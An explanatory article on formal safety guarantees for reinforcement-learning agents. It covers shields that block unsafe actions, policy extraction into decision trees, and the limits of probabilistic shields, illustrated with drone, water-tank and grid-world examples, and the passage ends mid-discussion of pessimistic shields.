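# Runtime monitoring and policy extraction as routes to safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning agents

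## What a safety guarantee for a learned policy consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, towards a high total reward. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Such networks have mastered Go, and researchers have applied them to driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the lack of any proof that these networks will act safely a major barrier to deployment.

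There are two main ways to supply a proof. One leaves the network unchanged and checks its actions while it runs, blocking those that lead to danger. The other replaces the network with a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, that people can prove theorems about. Both use the same few definitions.

### The learning problem

The standard description of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action, a reward function, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a delivery drone as its example. The states are cells of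 a city map, some of which contain buildings, and the actions are the four compass directions. A south-west wind sometimes pushes a drone that steers north into the cell to the north-east.

Two functions recur throughout the field. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy π from there. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards:

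Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), and V(s) = Q(s, π(s)),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The gap V(s) − Q(s, a) is therefore the price of one departure from the policy. In open air it is small. In a cell next to a building it can be everything the agent had left to earn, and some methods for extracting simpler policies make use of exactly this difference.

### Why penalties and cost limits are not enough

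Penalising accidents in the reward does not guarantee that a policy avoids them, because an agent that maximises expected reward will risk an accident whenever the expected gain outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for a delivery and loses 1,000 for a crash. A short cut between two towers ends in a crash once in 1,000 flights, while the safe route takes longer and is worth only 8 points after discounting. The short cut is worth 8.99 points on average (0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000), so the best policy under this reward takes it and crashes once in 1,000 flights. A penalty ten times as large makes the drone choose the safe route here, but it would still take a short cut with a crash risk of one in 10,000, which is worth about 9 points on average. If every flight carries some small risk, a large enough penalty keeps the drone on the ground.

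Designers also badly misjudge how heavily to penalise crashes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much crash risk published reward functions for self-driving cars tolerate. All nine that they could assess this way tolerated at least as much crash risk as that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Of the 19 publications they reviewed, 13 rewarded rules of thumb for good driving instead of good outcomes. One of these reward functions penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

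An agent that learns from a penalty to avoid crashes has to crash during training. Even after training, nothing rules out an unsafe action in a state the agent rarely encountered, because the network only approximates the best policy.

A more careful formulation separates safety from reward. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, say 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the task is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected discounted cost at or below a limit d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) objects that the limit applies to an average over runs, so it does not constrain any single run, and that discounting lets a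 policy meet the limit by delaying its violations. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 0.01, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 satisfies the constraint, since 0.99 to the power of 500 is about 0.0066.

Dropping the discount and fixing a horizon repairs the second fault. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash, which is a sensible quantity to bound. For a known model with few states, linear programming solves the constrained problem exactly, though Goodall and colleagues say this becomes intractable somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states. For larger models, people use approximate learning, and the algorithm only tries to meet the bound. A common method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Until the weight settles, the policy's cost swings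 above and below the limit.

Testing the finished policy provides limited assurance. If the drone completes 3,000 flights without a crash, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most one flight in 1,000 ends in a crash, provided that the flights were independent and that future flights resemble them. The second condition is a problem because a policy affects which states it later encounters, so small errors can add up over a long run. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy that is robust at every step may still lead to an accident.

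### Model, property and proof

A guarantee in the strict sense consists of a model of the environment, a property, and a proof that every run of the controlled system in that model has the property.

A water tank example shows how the parts fit together. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the safety requirement that the level in a tank should never fall below one litre. Suppose that, in the model, consumers draw at most one litre per step and an open inlet adds exactly one. The tank starts at five litres, and the policy opens the inlet whenever the level is below three.

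The proof uses the set of all levels of two litres or more. The tank starts in this set. From three litres or more, one step removes at most one litre, so at least two remain. Between two and three litres, the inlet is open and makes up for whatever consumers draw, so the level cannot fall. No step leaves the set, and the set contains no level below one litre, so the tank never drops below one litre in a run of any length.

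A set like this is called an inductive invariant. It contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and the system never leaves it under the given policy. With such a set, safety can be proved by checking single steps instead of infinitely many runs. Finding one can be hard because the most natural candidate, the set of all states that satisfy the specification, often fails. If the policy instead opened the inlet only below 1.5 litres, a tank at 1.6 litres would satisfy the specification but could violate it one step later by falling to 0.6 litres.

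Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake well before the edge, because past some point it can no longer stop in time, even though nothing bad has happened yet. The safe region excludes such states and consists of all those from which some policy can keep the system out of unsafe states forever. Game theorists call it the winning region, and control engineers call it a controlled invariant set. Unlike the tank's invariant, it does not depend on one particular policy.

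If a pipe bursts and the tank loses two litres per step, the level falls from five to three to one to zero. The proof is still correct, but it assumed that consumers draw at most one litre per step. In most failures of formal guarantees that matter in practice, the theorem is probably sound but describes an environment that differs from the real one. For an absolute guarantee, the model must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. It need not be accurate in every detail, and a coarse model with finitely many states can be conservative even when the environment has infinitely many.

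In most of this work, the property is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. Formally, a finite initial part of a run is a bad prefix if no continuation can make the whole run satisfy the property, and a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. "The drone never hits a building" is one example. Another is "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", but checking this property requires memory. One can add a small automaton that counts the seconds and include its state in the environment's state. A violation then means reaching an unsafe state, as in the drone example.

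A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. No finite run violates it, since a drone that has not delivered its parcel may still do so. With a deadline added, "the drone delivers within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because a violation is certain once 30 minutes pass without a delivery. The distinction matters for any component that works at run time, because it can observe only a finite part of the run. A safety proof by itself also does not show that the drone will complete its task, since a drone that never takes off satisfies the requirement never to fly into a building.

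How strong a guarantee can be depends on what is known about the environment. An absolute guarantee has the form "whatever the wind does, the drone never hits a building". It requires a list of everything that can happen in each state, but no probabilities, and the proof treats the environment as an opponent. If some possible outcome can always cause a violation, no such proof exists, and the alternative is a probabilistic guarantee, such as "the probability of hitting a building within the next 100 moves is at most 0.1 per cent". Here 0.1 per cent is the risk threshold and 100 moves is the horizon. The horizon is needed because a risk that never drops below some fixed level per move, however small, becomes a certainty over unlimited time.

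Such a bound requires known transition probabilities. If they are estimated from data, the guarantee is statistical, such as "with 95 per cent confidence, given the recorded flights, the probability is at most 0.1 per cent". This is called a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The 0.1 per cent limits the risk that the drone is unlucky, and the 95 per cent confidence allows for a misleading sample. *RECREG* (2026) presents a method for keeping an agent safe while it learns, in three versions whose guarantees weaken as less is known about the transition probabilities. If they are known exactly, the method guarantees safety from the beginning of training. If they are estimated from observation, it offers statistical guarantees. Without any model, it learns an estimate of the risk directly and guarantees only convergence.

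### Two routes to a proof

Many people also try to prove properties of the network itself. The most mature tools check single decisions, for instance whether a network with an obstacle straight ahead ever chooses "forward" under bounded sensor noise. Computing an exact answer is NP-hard, the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the size of the network, and the answer covers only one step. A proof about whole runs has to feed the network's output through the environment's dynamics repeatedly. Marzari and colleagues explain that the approximations that make this feasible become more conservative as the horizon grows. Both routes below avoid this difficulty by keeping the network out of the proof.

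The first approach places a shield between the network and the world. The shield checks each proposed action against a model and blocks or replaces any action not shown to be safe. Since only safe actions get through, an absolute guarantee holds for any policy behind the shield, whether finished, half-trained or random. Shielding can therefore cover training as well as use, and retraining the network does not invalidate the proof. But the proof applies to the policy and shield together, so it establishes nothing about the network alone, and removing the shield removes the guarantee. A monitor provides less because it watches a run and raises an alarm without changing the action. A theorem about a monitor covers only its verdicts, and a person or another component has to act on them.

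The second route, policy extraction, removes the network from the deployed system. A program runs the trained network, called the oracle, on many states, records the actions it outputs, and trains a simpler policy to imitate them. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses decision trees, which can represent complicated policies and have enough structure for existing verification tools. The proof is about the tree acting in a model of the environment. It remains valid even if the tree imitates the oracle poorly, though the tree may then perform poorly. The proof does not show that the oracle is safe, even if the two agree on every state that anyone has tried. Extraction begins only after training ends, so it offers no protection while the oracle is still learning.

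Replacing the network with a decision tree does not remove the need for a model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a tree never loses at a toy game based on Pong, whose dynamics they could write down as equations. They had no such equations for the Atari original, so they could not set up the same proof.

### Where the two routes came from

The idea of guarding an untrusted controller is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces shielding to the run-time monitoring of programs and the formal supervision of control software in engineering. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-understood controller can take over from a complex one. In 2015 Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer, Robert Könighofer and Chao Wang introduced shield synthesis for reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs.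 They proposed constructing a component from a specification to enforce that specification at run time.

Mohammed Alshiekh, Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and other co-authors then applied shields to reinforcement learning in a paper that circulated in 2017 and was published in 2018. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published a related approach based on theorem proving in 2018. Bastani and colleagues published their extraction algorithm, VIPER, the same year. It drew on two older techniques: model compression, in which a large network guides the training of a smaller or more structured model, and imitation learning.

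## Shields that block every action leading to danger

The strictest shields block an action if any behaviour of the environment, however unlikely, could make it lead to an unsafe state. A program builds such a shield from a safety property and a model that lists the possible outcomes of each action. Before training starts, the program solves a game between the agent and the environment and stores the allowed actions for each state. At run time, the shield only looks up the current state.

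### Building the game

The first step is to remove everything from the model that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists the temperature and the position of the goal as details to leave out. Goodall and colleagues use a version of Pac-Man in which the player collects coins and avoids a ghost. The coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the player, so the model can omit them. Each coin is either still there or already taken, so omitting ten coins divides the number of states by up to 1,024. The reduced model may be small enough to solve even when finding the best policy for the full environment is infeasible.

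Next, the program turns the property into an automaton, which reads a run step by step and remembers just enough to detect a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this on a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre per second flows out, and an open valve lets in between one and two. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", the rule for closing the valve reads:

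G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The automaton for this rule records the current setting and how long the valve has kept it. The program combines the automaton with the model of the tank, so that each state of the combined system includes both the water level and the automaton's state. The combined system has 602 states.

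The program then discards any probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that may pick any outcome the model allows, which in the tank means setting the flows. The resulting shield never opens the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds, during which six litres may flow in and none out. From 93 litres the level reaches 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100, which the specification forbids. The valve may close only at four litres or more, because three litres could drain away before it can open again. The program derives both limits, which are not in the specification, by planning ahead.

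### Computing the dangerous states

A state is dangerous if the environment can force the system from there into an unsafe state, whatever the agent does. The program finds these states by working backwards. It starts with the set D₀ of unsafe states and repeats one step:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ plus every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome in Dₖ.

When a round adds no new state, the program has reached a fixpoint and stops. The remaining states form the safe region. The computation takes time proportional to the total number of states and transitions in the game graph.

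On the drone's city map, columns have numbers and rows have letters, with row A at the southern edge. Whether the drone steers north or east, the south-west wind may push it into the cell to the north-east. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cells 5A and 5B belong to a building, and 4A is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into 5B whether it steers north or east. To see more than one round, suppose the building fills 5A to 5D, there are no other buildings, and the drone can steer only north or east.

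| Round | Cell | North may lead to | East may lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A | 4B or 5B | 5A or 5B | dangerous |
| 1 | 4B | 4C or 5C | 5B or 5C | dangerous |
| 1 | 4C | 4D or 5D | 5C or 5D | dangerous |
| 1 | 4D | 4E or 5E | 5D or 5E | safe, north only |
| 2 | 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B | dangerous |
| 2 | 3B | 3C or 4C | 4B or 4C | dangerous |
| 2 | 3C | 3D or 4D | 4C or 4D | safe, north only |
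| 3 | 2A | 2B or 3B | 3A or 3B | dangerous |
| 3 | 2B | 2C or 3C | 3B or 3C | safe, north only |
| 4 | 1A | 1B or 2B | 2A or 2B | safe, north only |

The fourth round adds no more dangerous cells, so they form a triangle in front of the building. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the safe region. In 1A it therefore blocks steering east, although the building is four columns away. Steering east could take the drone to 2A, and three gusts in a row would then carry it through 3B and 4C into 5D, whichever way it steered.

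Which cells are dangerous depends on what the drone can do. If it could also steer west without being blown off course, it could back out of 4A, and none of these cells would be dangerous. The shield would then block only moves that could hit the building directly.

### Why the shield is safe and blocks no more than it must

The safety proof works like the one for an inductive invariant. The run starts in the safe region. Every state there has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the run in that region, whatever the environment does. Therefore, under any policy, the shield never runs out of allowed actions and the run never reaches an unsafe state.

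The shield also never alters a policy that is already safe, a property that Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a dangerous state, from which the environment can force a violation. A policy that takes a blocked action is therefore unsafe in at least one environment that fits the model. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP in which everything the model allows happens with positive probability, so the blocked action carries a risk of violation that no later choice can remove.

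With such a shield, the agent can follow every safe policy but no unsafe one. Goodall and colleagues conclude that the best policy under the shield is also the best of all absolutely safe policies, a guarantee that penalties in the reward do not provide.

Both properties hold relative to the model. A coarse model may include outcomes that never occur in reality, and the shield then blocks harmless actions. If something happens that the model rules out, the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues treats the game as won from that point on, and the shield allows every action. This is because they require the shield to work only in environments that match the model.

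### Training behind a shield

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, which is called action masking. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, and several common algorithms have versions that do, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

A shield placed after the agent's choice lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. It works with any learning algorithm and with policies that are already trained. The replacement can be a fixed action, such as braking, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

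Replacement raises the question of which action should get credit for the reward. Suppose a drone in 4D proposes east, the shield substitutes north, and the drone goes on to deliver its parcel. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises crediting north, the action that the drone actually took, because otherwise the agent associates the reward with the wrong action. This leaves open what the agent should learn about east. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

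- The agent records a penalty for east. It learns that the action is bad without ever crashing, though nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids it.
- The agent records the same reward for east as for north. It may then go on proposing east, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing it.

In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues compared these options on a 15-by-9 grid where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent. The agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path, while those that proposed a single action or received penalties found worse ones. One small grid is weak evidence against penalties, but it shows that the choice can affect what the agent learns even when the shield keeps it safe. Masking requires no such choice because the agent selects only from allowed actions.

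Some learning algorithms are proven to converge to the best policy in any MDP. The proof also covers shielded training if the shield stays fixed, because the environment and the shield together are then another MDP from the agent's point of view. If the shield picks replacement actions at random, the probabilities must not change over time, or the same proposed action in the same state would have different effects early and late in training.

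The agent must also be able to observe the shield's memory. When the tank holds 50 litres, whether the shield allows the valve to close depends on how long the valve has been open, so an agent that sees only the water level cannot tell whether closing it is allowed. Where the current state alone determines which actions are safe, as on the drone's map, the agent needs no extra input. Meeting these conditions does not provide a convergence proof for an algorithm that lacks one without the shield, as algorithms that use deep neural networks usually do.

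### Experiments and current tools

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment with two drones on a grid. The agent controls one and must deliver packages without hitting a building or the other drone. The model assumes that the second drone tries to collide, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves. The agent receives a reward at the goal, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for every step. The experimenters trained agents with maskable PPO at its default settings and averaged results over five runs.

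The shielded agent never violated the safety property. The unshielded agent violated it many times, and the chart of its cumulative violations over about 100,000 time steps goes up to 1,500. It eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time.

The proof already rules out violations, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software was implemented correctly. The faster learning is an empirical result, and the task favours shielding because the hard part is avoiding the other drone, which the shield does using a model of the environment that the unshielded agent lacks. In other tasks the benefit is smaller. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing the Atari game Seaquest, it stopped breaking the rules about when its submarine may surface, but its score did not change. Shielding can also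 slow learning, since an agent may learn something useful from visiting unsafe states.

Few reinforcement-learning researchers have used shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to a lack of convenient software. They develop Tempest, which they believe is the only available tool for computing shields in probabilistic environments. Until recently, users had to describe the environment in PRISM, a specialised modelling language, run Tempest from the command line and write their own code to connect the resulting table to their training program.

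Their new Python library, TempestPy, makes that connection through Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments. They also extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery tiles and additional moving characters. In the extended version, MiniGridSafe, shielded training takes three steps:

1. A call to `write_prism()` generates the PRISM model from the grid world.
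2. A `ShieldFactory` computes, once and before training, the risk of every action in every state. The user sets the highest acceptable risk, which is zero for an absolute guarantee.
3. A `PreShieldWrapper` encloses the environment and gives the learning algorithm a mask of allowed actions at every step.

Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The adversary follows a fixed patrol route, but the generated model lets it move as an opponent would. With the acceptable risk set to zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training. These results are averages over five runs.

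In MiniGridSafe, the model matches the environment because the software generates one from the other. For any other environment, users must write the PRISM model themselves, and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. Pranger and Könighofer call building a faithful model a formidable challenge. A second current library, MASA-Safe-RL from Goodall and colleagues, has tutorial notebooks on the automaton, the combined model and shielded training.

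### Large models and several agents

The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of features. Two drones on a 20-by-20 grid can occupy 160,000 combinations of cells, and four drones about 25.6 billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites methods that handle environments with billions of states but says real applications will probably require handling far more states. Tempest currently stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this with symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states by compact formulas.

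Shielding is harder with several learning agents. A central shield has to communicate with every agent at every step and check their joint action, and ten drones with four directions each have more than a million joint actions in every state. The alternative is to give each drone its own shield, but whether one drone's action is safe then depends on what the others do. If each shield assumes that the other drones are trying to collide with its own, two drones that meet in a narrow street may have no safe action left, even though both would be safe if they kept to the right.

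Most verification problems for such distributed systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Researchers have nevertheless built both central and separate shields for particular systems. In one approach that Pranger and Könighofer mention, researchers prove each agent safe under assumptions about the others, so they can analyse a large system in parts.

### Goals that the agent must eventually reach

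A shield of this kind can keep a drone from crashing or from making delivery impossible, for instance by draining its battery too far from the destination, but it cannot make the drone deliver. Keeping delivery possible is sometimes enough, because an agent that keeps trying every allowed action now and then, as many do during training, will eventually reach the goal as long as it stays within reach.

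Otherwise, the shield has to force the agent towards the goal at some point, and no point is clearly right, because no finite delay violates a liveness property. Whenever the shield steps in, it may override a policy that would have reached the goal a little later. The guarantee that the shield never alters a satisfactory policy therefore cannot extend to liveness properties. One way to decide when to step in is to assign penalties to both violations and interventions and weigh them against each other.

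*Follow the STARs* presents a shield that acts after the agent chooses an action and covers all omega-regular objectives, a broad class that includes liveness goals such as "visit the charging station again and again". The shield uses strategy templates, each of which describes many successful strategies, so it can adapt to the agent instead of imposing a single plan.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that revises its own specification, written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that can express both safety and liveness but remains tractable. The revision keeps the liveness goals achievable and weakens them only where necessary. In a mine-pump controller and in Seaquest, agents with this shield earned close to the best possible reward while complying fully with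 the specification. If a revision weakens a goal, however, compliance means meeting the weaker goal. The convergence argument also doesn't cover a shield that changes during training.

### When no action is safe

If the starting state is dangerous, no shield can give an absolute guarantee. TempestPy then allows the actions with the lowest risk, so training can continue without the guarantee. Anyone relying on a zero-risk shield should therefore check that the starting state is in the safe region.

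Worst-case models can easily leave a shield with no action it can allow, because they treat a one-in-a-million event the same as a likely one. If the model includes the possibility that a drone's motor fails at any moment, every state in the air is dangerous. Leaving motor failures out of the model restores the formal guarantee, but the guarantee is then too optimistic because it ignores those failures.

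Even where an absolutely safe policy exists, following it may reduce the agent's reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a second drone experiment in which the wind blows the drone off course with a probability of 5 per cent. The drone whose shield allowed no risk had to fly all the way around a building, and it earned less reward than drones whose shields allowed a small risk and let them pass between the buildings.

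## Shields that allow a limited probability of failure

On the drone's map, an absolute shield forbids steering east in 1A because three gusts in a row could then cause a crash. If the chance of a gust is 5 per cent per move, this happens about once in 8,400 attempts. Many operators would accept that risk for a shorter flight.

A shield can allow actions that might lead to failure if the model includes the probability of each outcome and the operator sets a risk threshold. But keeping the total risk below a threshold is harder than ruling out risk, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the policy would do in runs that never take place.

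### Computing the smallest possible risk

An absolute shield only needs to know whether a state is dangerous. A probabilistic shield needs a number for each state, namely the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve. Let xₕ(s) be this probability for a run of h steps that starts in state s. If s is unsafe, xₕ(s) = 1. For every other state, x₀(s) = 0, and for h ≥ 1:

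xₕ(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The sum for a single action is the risk of that action, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The computation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

Take the map on which a building fills 5A to 5D and the drone can steer only north or east. With a 5 per cent chance of a gust, the smallest possible risks in four of its cells are:

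| Cell | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 5% | 9.75% | 14.26% |
| 4B | 5% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 3A | 0 | 0.25% | 0.725% |
| 3B | 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The safest action in 4B is north. The wind blows the drone straight into 5C with probability 0.05. Otherwise the drone reaches 4C, where the next move carries the same risk, so the risk over two steps is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. An absolute shield treats all four cells as equally dangerous, although the risk in 4A is 57 times that in 3B.

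### Limiting the risk of each action

The obvious way to use these numbers is to check each action separately. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that allows an action if its risk over the next h steps is at most a limit ε. The agent can still end up by chance in a state where no action meets the limit, so the designer has to specify a fallback, such as landing or taking the safest action available.

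The earlier drone experiment, in which the wind had a 5 per cent chance of blowing the drone off course, tested this rule. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the shields used a horizon of 20 steps and limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which passes close to the buildings. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them.

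Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned fastest and earned more reward than even the unshielded agent. On this grid, a moderate limit removed the worst routes from the search and left the good ones. But the limits applied to single decisions, so the experiment does not show that at most 3 or 5 per cent of flights would crash.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a relative limit instead, in work that circulated as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) and appeared at a conference in 2020. As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate the rule in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the shield allows an action if

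δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield allows everything.

### How acceptable risks add up

Neither rule limits the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues show this with an example that can be applied to a drone flight. The drone encounters two shortcuts, each with a 0.1 probability of a crash, and can avoid either by taking a safe detour. It then has to land, which also carries a 0.1 probability of a crash. The risk threshold for the flight is 0.2.

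| Short cuts taken | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| Both | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

A flight may therefore include either short cut but not both. Taking the first and then flying as safely as possible carries a risk of 0.19, so a shield with ε = 0.2 allows it. If the drone survives, the second short cut also has a risk of 0.19, because the calculation covers only the rest of the flight. The shield therefore allows both, and the probability of a crash over the whole flight is 0.271. With ten short cuts before the landing, the shield would allow all ten, and the drone would crash on 69 per cent of flights.

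Tuning δ does not help because the risks are the same at both short cuts. At each one, the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and the short cut has a risk of 0.19, so a δ below about 0.53 allows both short cuts and a higher δ allows neither.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar case and knowingly accepts the gap. Its objection to a shield with a memory of past risks is that such a shield blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. The paper instead keeps the principle behind absolute shields, that an action is allowed as long as the agent can still meet the specification afterwards. This position is reasonable if the threshold is meant to limit the danger ahead at each moment. But an operator who wants at most 20 per cent of flights to crash needs a limit on the risk measured from take-off, which the rule doesn't provide.

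The relative rule can also fail within a single step. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the safest action has a risk of exactly 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.15. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the riskier action, although its risk exceeds the threshold. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk and behaves like an absolute shield. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ strictly between 0 and 1 there are environments where the rule is too lax and others where it is needlessly strict.

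### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

An absolute shield guarantees safety and never alters a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both in every environment when the allowed probability of failure is strictly between 0 and 1. The result holds even for shields that use the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the policy chose its earlier actions. It assumes only that the shield receives this history and the policy's proposed choice, and returns the choice to carry out.

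The proof needs five states. A drone takes off, and a gust carries it to the left or the right of a tower, each with a probability of 0.5. On either side, it can fly on and land safely, or turn into the tower and crash. The five states are the start, left, right, landed and crashed. The deliberate crash stands for any action that is risky but rewarding. With a threshold of 0.5, three of the four possible fixed plans are safe:

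| Policy | On the left | On the right | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | flies on | flies on | 0 |
| B | crashes | flies on | 0.5 |
| C | flies on | crashes | 0.5 |
| D | crashes | crashes | 1 |

A shield that never alters a safe policy must leave B and C alone, so it has to allow B's crash on the left and C's crash on the right. Suppose policy D runs behind this shield. If the gust carries the drone to the left, the history and the proposed action are exactly the same as under B, and if it carries the drone to the right, they are the same as under C. The shield allows the crash in both cases, so the drone crashes on every flight and the shield is not safe. A safe shield has to block at least one of the two crashes, and it then alters B or C.

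With a threshold of 0 the conflict disappears, because B and C are themselves unsafe and the shield may block both crashes. For any other threshold below 1, a random step before the gust produces the same conflict. For example, if the threshold is 0.1, the random step could make the drone immediately crash with probability 0.05 or land with probability 0.85, and otherwise reach the tower. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the drone crashes at the tower at most half the time.

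A component that could inspect the whole policy could tell B from D. For a neural network, however, that means working out what the network would do in every possible run, which shielding is meant to avoid.

### Assuming the best or the worst about other runs

A shield observes only one run, but the probability of failure depends on all possible runs, so the shield must make an assumption about what the policy would do in the others. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible everywhere else, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes that it acts as dangerously as possible.

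Let L(s) be the lowest and H(s) the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s, over all policies. A choice d may be a single action or a random mix of actions. L(s, d) and H(s, d) are the corresponding probabilities if the agent makes choice d in s and then behaves as safely, or as dangerously, as it can. The shields keep two different tallies:

incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (L(sₖ, dₖ) − L(sₖ))

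incurred safety = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (H(sₖ) − H(sₖ, dₖ))

Here sₖ is the state at step k, dₖ is the choice made there, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability that the run reaches this point by the same path, given the choices made so far. The sums include the choice the policy now proposes.

The optimistic shield allows the choice if the incurred risk is at most the threshold minus L(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The pessimistic shield allows it if the incurred safety is at least H(s₀) minus the threshold. When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

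Suppose the drone with two short cuts tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first. The threshold is again 0.2.

- **Optimistic shield:** The lowest possible risk at the start is 0.1. After the coin toss it is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.045. The limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the shield allows the toss.
- **Pessimistic shield:** The highest possible risk at the start is 0.271. After the coin toss it is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, so the incurred safety is 0.0405. The shield requires 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it refuses the toss and sends the drone on the detour.

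If the drone always takes the second short cut, the optimistic shield lets it exceed the threshold. The drone reaches the second short cut via the first with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Taking the second adds 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0405 to the tally, bringing it to 0.0855. The drone arrives by the detour with probability 0.5, and the tally on that path rises to 0.09. Both tallies are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, yet the drone crashes with probability 0.2305. Each tally omits the extra risk that the policy takes on the other path.

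The pessimistic shield, by contrast, is too strict. It never allows the first short cut, even to a policy that would take only that one and would crash with an acceptable probability of 0.19. A drone that takes the first detour has an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, which exceeds the required 0.071, so the shield then allows the second short cut.

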